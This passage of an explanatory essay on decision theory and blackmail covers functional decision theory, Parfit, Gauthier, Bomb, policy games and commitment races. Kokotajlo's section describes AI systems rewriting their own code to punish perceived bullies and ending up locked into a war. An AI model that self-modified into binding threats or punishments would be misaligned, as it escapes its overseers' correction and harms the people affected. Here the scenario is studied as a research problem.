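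In the original version, a disposition justifies an act if the person acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better. The captive acquired his disposition to refuse for that reason, so he should refuse.

Gauthier then required that the person still have reason to believe this. The captive no longer does, because the disposition is about to get him killed, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already saved the captive's life by keeping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Becoming a threat-ignorer has then made his life better on the whole, so the revised view again implies that he should die for a coconut. Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the captive will soon be free if he gives in this one time.

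Parfit suggested a further revision on Gauthier's behalf, under which a disposition justifies an act only if having it still makes the person's life go better when he acts. The captive may then give up the coconut, but the traveller from the desert may also keep his money, because his trustworthiness was useful when he was asking for a ride and does nothing for him once he is home. Parfit thought Gauthier could then no longer defend keeping promises that one could break quickly and in secret. Anyone who justifies acts by dispositions will find it hard to let the captive give in without also letting the traveller break his promise.

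Gauthier argued that a disposition to ignore threats may be less valuable from the start if it makes an exception for cases where ignoring them would be disastrous. This was his answer to the objection that the captive simply chose too crude a disposition. On the island, the exception would make the disposition worthless, since ignoring any threat to set off the bomb would be disastrous.

Parfit also returned to the man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. Gauthier defended the man's crazy behaviour as rational because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. So Parfit supposed that the robber sees the man swallow the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, but it comes from a disposition that is protecting him, so Gauthier has to call it rational. Parfit found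 that very hard to believe. He thought a policy like this needs only the disposition, and the acts it leads to are unwelcome side effects.

Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's theory, and he complained as a referee that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't discussed it. But they avoid Gauthier's problem with the burning manuscripts. An FDT agent considers each output of her decision procedure separately, and nobody's forecast depends on whether she would burn her manuscripts, so she keeps them. The captor's threats do depend on whether the captive would refuse, so an FDT agent in the captive's place would keep the coconut, provided that the captor seldom forgets. Parfit's argument against deriving the rationality of an act from the usefulness of a disposition doesn't apply to her reasoning, because she claims to be assessing the choice itself, but she still has to accept dying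 for a coconut.

### Intending to drink a toxin

A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka separates forming an intention from carrying it out. In the version described by Levy (2009) in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, a trustworthy billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes one day of pain. A brain scanner will check for the intention tonight, and if she has it, she will be paid tomorrow morning, whether or not she later drinks the toxin.

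Kavka argued that she can't win the million, although it looks easy. By tomorrow afternoon, whether she has the money will already be settled, so she will have no good reason to drink and a strong reason not to. She knows this tonight, and people can't intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do.

Philosophers who want her to win often reply that drinking is rational because it was rational to form the intention and nothing unexpected has happened since. Levy rejects this, because the million is a reason to intend to drink, while drinking itself brings only pain. Saying that she has made a promise to herself doesn't help either, since she made it to serve her own interests, and by the afternoon breaking it serves them better.

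Gauthier would compare whole courses of action. If she intends to drink the toxin and does, she gets $1 million and a day of pain, which is plainly better than getting nothing by doing neither. But this comparison leaves out the best course, in which she forms the intention, collects the money and pours the toxin away. If Kavka is right, she can't plan to do this, though it could still happen if she honestly intended to drink and then changed her mind.

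The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas a blackmailer cares about what his victim will actually do. If the billionaire instead paid people whom he predicted would drink, the puzzle would become Parfit's hitchhiker, and people who would later change their minds would seldom be paid. This matters for Parfit's claim that the act is only a side effect. When a threatener predicts acts well, a victim usually can't get the benefit of being a refuser unless she would in fact refuse. But if he has already predicted wrongly, she has lost that benefit whether or not she refuses.

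### One dollar against ruin

Schwarz's example of a victim who can escape ruin for $1 is meant to make refusing look as bad as possible. Schwarz later clarified that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even an FDT agent might receive his demand. The victim is also rationally certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to anyone.

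How reliable is "extremely reliable"? Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, payers always receive the demand, and the blackmailer always carries out his threat when refused. The break-even condition then gives these average losses:

| Share of refusers he threatens by mistake | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1 | Pay |
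| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $1 | Pay |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | Neither |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 cent | $1 | Refuse |

An FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who misjudges one person in 100,000, even though most people would call him extremely reliable. She disagrees with Schwarz only when the blackmailer makes fewer than one mistake in a million and she is nearly certain that he is that accurate. If she thought there was even one chance in 10,000 that he sends the demand to everyone, refusing would cost her $100 on average, and she would pay. The example therefore counts against FDT only if we take seriously a degree of accuracy that no human blackmailer has. People may feel that she should obviously pay partly because they quietly doubt that he is so accurate.

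Some of that feeling survives when the accuracy is clearly stated. Suppose 100 million people each face a blackmailer of the most accurate kind in the table. If they would all refuse, one of them is ruined and loses $1 million, while the rest lose nothing. If they would all pay, they lose $100 million in total. Refusing is clearly the better policy for the group, and each member would choose it beforehand. But the one who receives the demand knows that she is the exception. Refusing costs her $999,999 more than paying, and her loss doesn't help the others, who are safe whatever she does.

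### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the conflict even sharper with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had expected the agent to take the right box and so had put a bomb in the left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

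CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. She reasons that if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100.

With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, the policy of taking the left box is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion, which is about a trillion times what the world produces in a year. People accept far greater risks of death than this to save $100, for example by driving to a cheaper shop. Someone who thought no sum of money could outweigh even a tiny chance of death would still take the right box.

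MacAskill thinks the verdict violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. She doesn't need expected values, because nothing is uncertain. Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for cases very close to certainty would work just as well.

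The case depends on what the simulated agent saw, which the story leaves open. A reader of MacAskill's essay pointed out that if the simulated agent saw an empty left box, the predictor never tested how the agent would respond to a bomb. An updateless agent could then adopt the policy "take the left box if it is empty, and the right box if there is a bomb in it", and lose nothing by it. The FDT agent burns only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note. For that to happen, the predictor must have written the note, simulated someone reading it, and then left the note and the bomb in place only if that simulated reader took the right box.

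Set up like this, Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. Pragmatic FDT compares it to a ransomware attack, in which an extortionist encrypts a company's data and demands money to restore it. Taking the right box corresponds to paying $100 and recovering the data, and taking the left box, which contains the bomb, corresponds to refusing and suffering a much larger loss. The extortionist predicts the company's answer and doesn't attack if he expects a refusal. The only addition to MacAskill's story is the extortionist's motive, which is that a refused attack wastes his effort and may attract the police. In this version, a policy of refusing looks quite ordinary. Once in a trillion trillion times the extortionist predicts wrongly and the company loses its data, but pragmatic FDT treats that loss as acceptable because the policy wins in all the other cases.

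This reading explains why anyone would want the policy, but it also brings back considerations that MacAskill had deliberately removed. A real company has a reputation to protect, and its managers may hate to reward a thief, so a causal decision theorist might refuse too. Real extortionists also make far more mistakes. If one in a hundred refusers were attacked by mistake, a company facing a $100 demand would do better to refuse only if the loss from an attack was below $10,000. The last person in the universe has none of these ordinary reasons when she looks at the bomb, and she must decide whether to die for a policy that can no longer benefit her.

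### The gambler's complaint

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defended taking the left box in his comments on a draft of MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which were published with the essay. He compares critics to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational because he can now see the dice. The gambler should judge the bet by the odds at which he took it. In Bomb, people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, so Demski sees nothing strange in recommending that choice.

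The comparison is less helpful than it looks because the gambler who sees the dice has already lost his money, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take the right-hand box. A closer comparison is a gambler who may take back his stake after seeing the dice but leaves it on the table because it was a good bet. He would need some further reason to leave it, such as a casino that refuses bets from people who would take their money back. The predictor gives the agent a similar reason, since it also responds to what he would do, but it has already made its prediction by the time he chooses.

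Demski also gives a more general reason for using the original odds. He thinks a decision problem should come with a reliable way of putting agents into it. An agent's success then depends on how she does across all the cases this procedure might produce, including the far more common ones in which no bomb appears. These possibilities form a branching tree, and an updateless agent chooses the complete plan with the highest expected value at the root. A player who solves the game backwards, like the victim who pays a committed blackmailer, also requires her plan to be the best from every later point in the tree.

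MacAskill objected that going by earlier probabilities leads to silly choices. Suppose someone thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, she should still choose avocado. Demski replied that this confuses an act with a policy. Even before she tasted anything, her best policy was "choose whichever you turn out to like", and following it now means choosing hummus. Using the earlier probabilities changes her choice only when someone else's behaviour depends on how she would respond to what she sees. Demski's reply seems right about sandwiches, but for bombs it assumes the disputed point, that the best policy beforehand should decide what someone does now.

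Schwarz finds FDT's reasoning here odd. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the whole advantage of refusing comes from possibilities in which no demand arrives and the victim has nothing to refuse. An FDT agent is thus assessing an act by looking only at possibilities in which she doesn't perform it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that she is assessing the output of a procedure, which matters even when nothing triggers it, just as a guard dog may protect a house without ever biting anyone. But most people who ask whether she should refuse have in mind what would happen if she did, which is a different question.

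### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz and MacAskill reply that this depends on which agents one compares.

Among people who receive a demand from the $1 blackmailer, who makes one mistake in 100 million, the payers lose $1 each and the refusers are ruined. Across everyone he might have threatened, the refusers lose a cent on average and the payers lose $1. A reader told Schwarz that the first comparison is unfair because it considers only situations that FDT agents hardly ever get into, and would never get into with a perfect predictor. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind, and he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems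 arose. Selfish CDT agents generally win by that test, though he admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the better one.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to settle the matter by comparing decision theories only on fair problems, and they count Newcomb's problem as fair. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem.

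Schwarz asks what kind of dependence Yudkowsky and Soares mean. If an outcome counts as depending on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT will often do better. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings depend on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define the class of fair problems precisely. Demski concedes that their paper should have given a simple setting in which the claim is exact, and he suggests the branching trees, which can't represent an unfair problem. But an updateless agent chooses the best complete plan from the root of such a tree, so she will win if judged by that plan, and a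 causal decision theorist need not accept that measure.

Even a comparison of whole lives doesn't always favour FDT. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well not exist, so as an FDT agent he has them and is miserable. CDT agents in his position stay childless and live much better. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which the FDT agents do better. One can say that they are more likely to exist, which is what this man cares about most, but this counts people who were never born among the losers.

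Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that anyone would be pleased to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if parents should hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If he had seen that both boxes were full and she hadn't, he would hope she followed CDT and took both. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. Similarly, before a blackmailer forecasts how his target would respond, her friends should hope she would refuse, but once his demand has arrived, they should hope she pays.

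### Two questions, or one?

This suggests that the two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who wins, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure an agent should use.

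He proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including the act of paying, the habit of refusing, a person's character and the rules she teaches her children, and choosing in each case whatever has the best expected effects. A victim may then find that she should be the sort of person who refuses, even though refusing is the wrong act. Parfit's position is much the same. He emphasised that the usual Self-interest Theory recommends acquiring useful dispositions just as strongly as Gauthier's theory does, and that the two theories differ only about whether it is rational to act on them.

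In 2026 a defender of FDT suggested a similar compromise. He would call the study of what one should have committed to doing "commitment theory" and leave the word "rational" to the critics. He recommends that everyone commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and takes the left box in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self, and she can agree with Schwarz that these choices are irrational.

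Much of the dispute disappears under this division. Parfit, Schwarz and MacAskill all accept that being known to refuse threats can be beneficial, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that a victim who refuses a committed blackmailer loses more than one who pays him. Someone designing a program that will face good predictors can build it to refuse without deciding who is right about rationality.

But the two sides still disagree about people who never committed themselves. An FDT agent refuses even if she had never thought about blackmail before the demand arrived. On MacAskill's view, a victim with no habit of refusing should pay, because wishing she had been different no longer helps. Two readers of his essay similarly agreed that in Bomb, a selfish person would want to bind herself to the left box before opening her eyes, but that if she had failed to do so, it would be rational for her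 to take the right one.

FDT's critics and defenders also disagree about which policies are worth having, so the critics' separate answers about the act and the policy don't always match the FDT agent's single answer. MacAskill would judge a disposition by its effects. By that standard, the trading system in retro blackmail should decline the patch because the threatener already has its code, but an FDT system would install it.

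The hardest disagreement concerns an agent who does whatever she believes to be rational. She can't accept both of MacAskill's verdicts and live by them. If she believes that paying is rational, she will pay when threatened, so she isn't a refuser, and the blackmailer can foresee this. Gauthier similarly claimed about deterrence that people who thought retaliation irrational would be unable to intend it. Parfit answered that they might still manage it by indirect means such as drugs or hypnosis, or by getting themselves to believe that retaliation would be rational. But he denied that a belief becomes true because it is useful. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be worth having but still false.

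Demski thinks it counts against CDT and EDT that agents who follow them would often build successors that follow FDT, whereas an FDT agent would build another FDT agent. In his view, the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts. Parfit didn't require this of a theory. He thought any good theory should allow that irrationality is sometimes beneficial, in action as in belief, so he didn't count it against the Self-interest Theory that following it can make a person worse off. Gauthier had written that when a deterrer's threat fails, her reason for carrying it out is simply that her policy's expected value depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replied, "So what? Why should she remain faithful now?" He didn't accept that having once needed to be a refuser obliges anyone to remain one.

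## If refusing is a rational policy, is threatening one too?

A policy of refusing protects a victim because threateners adapt to it. But a threatener could reason the same way. If victims can tell that he always carries out his threats, those who would rather give in than suffer the harm will give in. He will then seldom have to carry out a threat, and when someone does refuse, he can regard what he loses by punishing her as part of a policy that usually succeeds. His argument matches the victim's step by step, yet the two policies can't both succeed against each other.

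### A game between policies

Suppose each party chooses a policy. The threatener either never threatens, or threatens and always follows through. The victim either pays or refuses whenever she receives a threat. In each cell, the threatener's payoff comes first:

| | Victim pays | Victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens and follows through | 1, −1 | −5, −10 |

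An equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which each party simply picks one policy:

- **Threaten, pay.** If he stopped threatening, he would get 0 instead of 1. If she refused, she would lose 10 instead of 1.
- **Do not threaten, refuse.** If he threatened, he would lose 5. She gets 0 whether or not she would have paid, so she can't gain by changing either.

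The second equilibrium is more fragile because the victim has no reason to prefer refusing if the threatener's policy is fixed. Paying is just as good as refusing when he never threatens and 9 points better when he does, so game theorists say that paying weakly dominates refusing. If there is even a tiny fixed chance that he will threaten her, she does better by paying.

The case for refusing therefore works only if the threatener's policy responds to hers. If he learns her policy and then picks his best reply, she loses 1 as a payer and nothing as a refuser. If he threatens every payer, refusing is still better as long as he mistakenly threatens fewer than 10% of refusers.

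But if she learns his policy and then picks her best reply, he gets 1 by threatening and nothing by holding back, so he should threaten. Each party has a winning policy if the other will adapt to it.

### Why better prediction doesn't settle it

In the usual blackmail stories, the threatener is an excellent predictor and uses his skill to choose his targets. This makes him the one who adapts. If the victim is an excellent predictor too, she can foresee that he will follow through, and adapt by paying. The result depends on who adapts:

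| | Victim adapts to his policy | Victim refuses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener adapts to her policy | Either equilibrium | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens regardless | 1, −1 | −5, −10 |

In the top left cell, he threatens if and only if she would pay, and she pays if and only if he would follow through. Both equilibria fit this description. Each party predicts the other correctly in both, so accurate prediction can't determine which one they end up in.

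This is like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who sees that his opponent has thrown out her steering wheel has to swerve. If she knew that he was wearing a blindfold, she would gain nothing by throwing out the wheel. Being able to see what the other party has done can therefore be a disadvantage.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on an AI safety research forum, describes what happens when both sides understand this. Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls them "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to them. When two such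 agents meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

Who comes "first" here depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and it gives way to any commitments it has learned about so far. A victim who studies a threatener before choosing her policy comes second, even if he won't make his own choice until next year. She comes first if she settles on a policy before thinking about him and he then studies her. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before thinking very much. Kokotajlo points out that they would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing early.

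Hasty commitments can conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One treats any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

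Two reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob can work together on a project, but both get nothing unless they agree on how to divide the gains. Bob can have 100 points as long as Ann takes no more than 50. Each point she takes above 50 reduces Bob's share by two points, so she can get 100 only if he gets nothing. The Nash solution gives Ann 50 and Bob 100, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 67. If Ann has committed to the second standard and Bob to the first, she won't accept less than 67 and he won't accept less than 100. No division satisfies both, and each sees the other as the bully.

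Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they are wise enough to choose their commitments well. He also thinks that such commitments would be easier for an AI system than for a person, because a program can alter its own code, whereas people can seldom bind themselves for life. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't really bind himself. He said he wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, though in 2020 he added that he considered them one of the most important things to think about.

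### When neither side updates

Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. The two sides' commitments can still conflict, because each side may start with different expectations.

Suppose the threatener initially thinks that 10% of victims refuse whatever he does, and that the rest will pay once they see that he follows through. Threatening then gains him 0.4 on average:

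0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

The victim initially thinks that 5% of threateners threaten everyone, and that the rest threaten only people who would pay. If she refuses, she loses 0.5 on average:

0.05 × 10 = 0.5

If the target pays, she loses 1. The threatener adopts a policy of threatening and she adopts a policy of refusing, so when they meet, he loses 5 and she loses 10. Both calculated correctly from their own expectations. Neither changes course after learning what the other is like, because each judged the policy by how it looked beforehand.

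The victim and the threatener could have chosen policies that leave more room for learning. For instance, she might refuse unless she discovers that he would have threatened her whatever her policy was. This avoids the collision but gives threateners a reason to become people who threaten everyone. Whether the exception is worth having depends again on her initial expectations, this time about how many threateners would respond this way.

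Some collisions happen because an agent failed to think of a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should revise its initial expectations to include it, then use them to reconsider its policy. A victim who had never imagined that someone might threaten everybody could then ask what policy she would have chosen if she had. This would correct some hasty commitments, but the two parties in the example collided even though they had already thought of everything relevant.

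Another proposal is for each agent to avoid simulating the other until it has committed itself, so that the other can't influence it. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argued for this, but within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The author thought it might still work, but only to keep slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster. Other proposals, known as safe Pareto improvements, also try to make conflict less harmful without deciding who should give way.

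### Does anything favour the victim?

One apparent difference between the two policies is that carrying out a threat costs the threatener something. But refusing costs the victim something too if he follows through. What matters is how much each side risks compared with what it hopes to gain. A committed threatener profits on average only if few enough victims refuse, and a refuser does better than a payer only if few enough threateners threaten everyone. The thresholds for the earlier examples are as follows, assuming that the remaining threateners predict perfectly:

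| | Threatening pays if the share of victims who refuse is below | Refusing pays if the share of threateners who threaten everyone is below |
|---|---|---|
| The game between policies | 16.7% | 10% |
| The private letters | 60% | 10% |
| Mechanical blackmail | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | 40% | 66.7% |

The cost of following through on a threat doesn't reliably favour the victim. With the private letters, the blackmailer can tolerate many more refusers than his victim can tolerate indiscriminate blackmailers, because publishing costs him only $5,000. In mechanical blackmail, the sides are almost exactly even. Only the trading system facing the virus has a clear advantage, because the researcher demands a great deal and would lose as much as the system if the virus went off.

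The victim also seems to have an advantage because she doesn't have to act first. If neither party acts, there is no threat and no loss, whereas a threatener has to send a demand to get anything. This makes "no threats" a natural outcome for both to expect, and if both expect it, neither has a reason to depart from it. But according to functional decision theory, a refuser needs no special preparation, and a threatener who accepts the theory can say the same about himself. He needs no deposit with an accomplice if victims can predict that his reasoning will always lead him to follow through. The natural outcome may also be hard to identify when the parties disagree about what they owe each other.

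A better argument for the victim applies when both parties reason alike and either could have been in the other's position. Each then in effect chooses one policy for both roles. If everyone threatens and refuses, the two parties lose 15 in total per encounter. If everyone threatens and pays, the gains and losses cancel out, and if nobody threatens, nobody loses anything. If making threats costs even a little, it is best that nobody threatens. With the private letters, for example, each successful demand costs the victim $10,000 and earns the blackmailer only $9,000. But this argument won't persuade a threatener who knows that he will never be a victim, unless he chooses as if he didn't know which role he would have.

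Finally, a victim can make her commitments conditional on the threatener's. She might say, "I refuse anyone who committed himself to threatening because he expected people like me to pay." He can respond by committing to follow through even against people who say this. In Parfit's island case, the captive could free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer only because his captor had not already threatened to disregard such a change. There is no highest level of commitment, so neither side can be sure of having the last word. Each party needs the other to read its commitment and respond to it, and conditional commitments don't guarantee this.

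### Programs that read one another

Computer scientists and game theorists study conditional commitments with program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. A victim can submit a program that always refuses, and the threatener can submit one that threatens only if the victim's program would pay. Neither player could then do better by submitting a different program. But the same is true if the threatener's program always threatens and the victim's program pays whenever the threatener's would follow through, so the game still has both equilibria.

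In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. Roughly, program games can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the other were trying to hurt her. In the game between policies, the threatener can always secure 0 by never threatening, and the victim can limit her loss to 1 by paying. So program games can sustain both equilibria and every compromise between them. They can even sustain wasteful outcomes. Suppose the threatener makes a threat in 40% of encounters and the victim refuses one threat in six. He then averages 0, she averages −1, and he carries out a threat in one encounter out of fifteen. Without threats, she would do better and he would do no worse. But she can't bring that about by changing only her own program, and he gains nothing by changing his.

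The proof uses programs that check whether the other player's program exactly matches a specified one. If it does, they carry out the agreed arrangement, and otherwise they punish the other player. The victim's program punishes the threatener by refusing, which leaves him with at most 0. The threatener's program punishes the victim by threatening and following through, which leaves her with at most −1. So neither player gains by submitting a different program.

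This works only if both players already expect the same arrangement. If the two programs are written for different arrangements, or if a stray space in one stops it from matching the text the other checks for, both punish, so he threatens and she refuses, which is the worst result for both. Later researchers have designed programs that respond to what another program does instead of to its exact text. These are less fragile, but the players still have to settle on one of the many possible equilibria.

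### Gauthier's revised test

Another approach is to argue that a rational agent can't sincerely make certain commitments. Gauthier did this in *Assure and Threaten*, where he withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence. He wanted a test that would let people keep promises that go against their interests without requiring them to carry out disastrous threats.

The test uses the idea of an intentionally restrictive act. If someone sincerely assures her neighbour that she will help him, she can't at the same time intend not to help. Not helping is therefore "intentionally incompatible" with her assurance, and giving the assurance restricts her later choices. When she has to choose whether to honour it, she compares two expectations:

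1. how well her life will go if she does the best thing that is compatible with her earlier acts
2. how well her life would have gone if she had performed no such restrictive act in the first place

If the first expectation is at least as good as the second, she should take the best action compatible with her commitment. If it is worse, her commitment has proved foolish, and she should take the best action now available to her.

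Gauthier applied this to a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's, and she can get help with her harvest only by sincerely assuring her neighbour that she will help him in return. She is about to sell her farm and move to Florida, so after he has helped her, she has nothing to gain by keeping her word. But even if she helps him, she is better off than if she had given no assurance and harvested alone, so she should help him.

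A threat that fails is different, because the threatener shouldn't carry it out. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one plans to stop. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if he does, but he stops anyway. If she carries out her threat, she will have no usable lane. If she had never made it, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. The threat was therefore foolish, and she shouldn't carry it out. Since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat. In the game between policies, a threatener whose only threat has failed compares −5 with 0 and drops it.

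The test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. She expects 6.4 from the exchange, so she would like to promise to return her neighbour's help. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to her, the test rules out helping him. Her neighbour gets 9 if he never helps her. If he does help, he gets 10 if she returns it and nothing if she doesn't. An 80% chance of 10 is worth only 8 to him, so he doesn't help.

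To reduce this problem, Gauthier allowed people to adopt policies that cover many threats or assurances. A company that retaliates whenever competitors cut their prices may lose money by doing so today, but it should still retaliate if it is better off overall than if it had never had the policy. With the payoffs above, a threatener who has collected from twenty payers and then meets a refuser should follow through, because he will still be 15 points ahead. If he has collected from only three and expects no more payments, he should not carry out the threat, because he would end up 2 points behind. Gauthier's test excludes what he called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever benefit him.

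The same test applies to a refusal that has failed to deter. Suppose the victim with the private letters had resolved to refuse a single blackmailer, but he threatens her anyway. Refusing now would lose her $100,000, whereas without her resolution she would have paid $10,000. By Gauthier's test, her resolution has proved foolish and she should pay. If she had a general policy of refusing, she should stick to it provided that it has saved her, or will save her, from at least nine other demands of the same size. Gauthier's test includes demands she has already avoided, whereas the argument from reputation includes only future ones. In mechanical blackmail, the policy would have to prevent 999 other demands, and to justify accepting ruin over $1 it would have to prevent 999,999. The test therefore rules out apocalyptic refusals as well as apocalyptic threats.

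This creates some asymmetry, but only if the threatener accepts the test too. Then he can't sincerely make a one-off threat, and his victim can safely refuse because she knows he won't follow through. If he has bound himself with a deposit instead, she should give in, and he can foresee that she will. Gauthier suggested that threatening might make sense only when other people are not fully rational, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of "threat resistance". He didn't develop the suggestion, and his own test limits the scope of such a policy.

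### MacIntosh's objection

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) judges Gauthier's test by Gauthier's own standard, that the correct way to deliberate is the one that makes a person's life go best. He thinks it is wrong to exclude threats by that standard. Suppose a country can almost certainly prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, and will almost certainly be attacked otherwise. Gauthier's revised test rules out this intention because having to retaliate would be a disaster, even though that is unlikely and an attack is likely without the intention. MacIntosh says this amounts to choosing intentions by their worst possible result instead of their expected value. A victim of threats could make the same complaint, because the test stops her from adopting a promising policy of refusal just because it would be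 very bad for her if it failed.

MacIntosh also doubts that the test supports even the assurances it is meant to allow. Once her neighbour has helped her, the farmer would do better to form a new intention to keep her labour for herself. Her desires haven't changed, so the same reasoning that favoured her first intention now favours dropping it. Her neighbour can foresee this, so won't help her. Gauthier replied in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed like this wouldn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agreed but thought Gauthier hadn't described a way of deliberating that avoids the problem.

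He also argues that the test leads to contradictory advice. Suppose a hypnotist could make the country's leader want to retaliate after an attack. Turning down the hypnotist would make her life go worse, so she should accept. But accepting would give her an intention that fails the test when judged by her current desires, so she should also turn him down.

MacIntosh's solution is to let reason change what people want. If the leader now wants to minimise all harm, she should come to make an exception in that desire for the harm of carrying out a threat she had to make to prevent an attack. Retaliating would then satisfy the desires she has when she acts, and she would have no reason to change back. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person wouldn't need a hypnotist, because her desires would change automatically when this was useful, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. In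 the same way, a blackmail victim could acquire the pride that protects Donald in Schwarz's example.

But a blackmailer could also come to want to carry out his threats. If he and his victim had both changed their desires, she would refuse and he would carry out the threat. MacIntosh allows an exception that might prevent this. A person's new desire gives her no reason to act if she learns that her commitment could never have influenced the other party. So a victim would pay a blackmailer who would have threatened her whatever her policy was, and a blackmailer would leave a victim alone if she would have refused whatever he did. Each side would then benefit from convincing the other that nothing could have influenced it, and would have a reason to make this true before the other did.

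## How can an agent tell a threat from an offer?

An agent who refuses every threat still wants to buy groceries, settle lawsuits and pay the driver who gets her out of the desert. In each case, as in blackmail, someone will do one thing if she pays and another if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which either a robber or a pharmaceutical company could propose. If she can't tell threats from offers, her policy will make her turn down useful trades.

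### Worse off than what?

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" gives an influential account of the difference. In his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and otherwise it is an offer.

To apply the account, one compares the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with what normally happens. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her money. Normally she can keep it without anyone hurting her, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent will give her no holiday if she doesn't pay. Nobody normally gives her free holidays, so the travel agent is making an offer.

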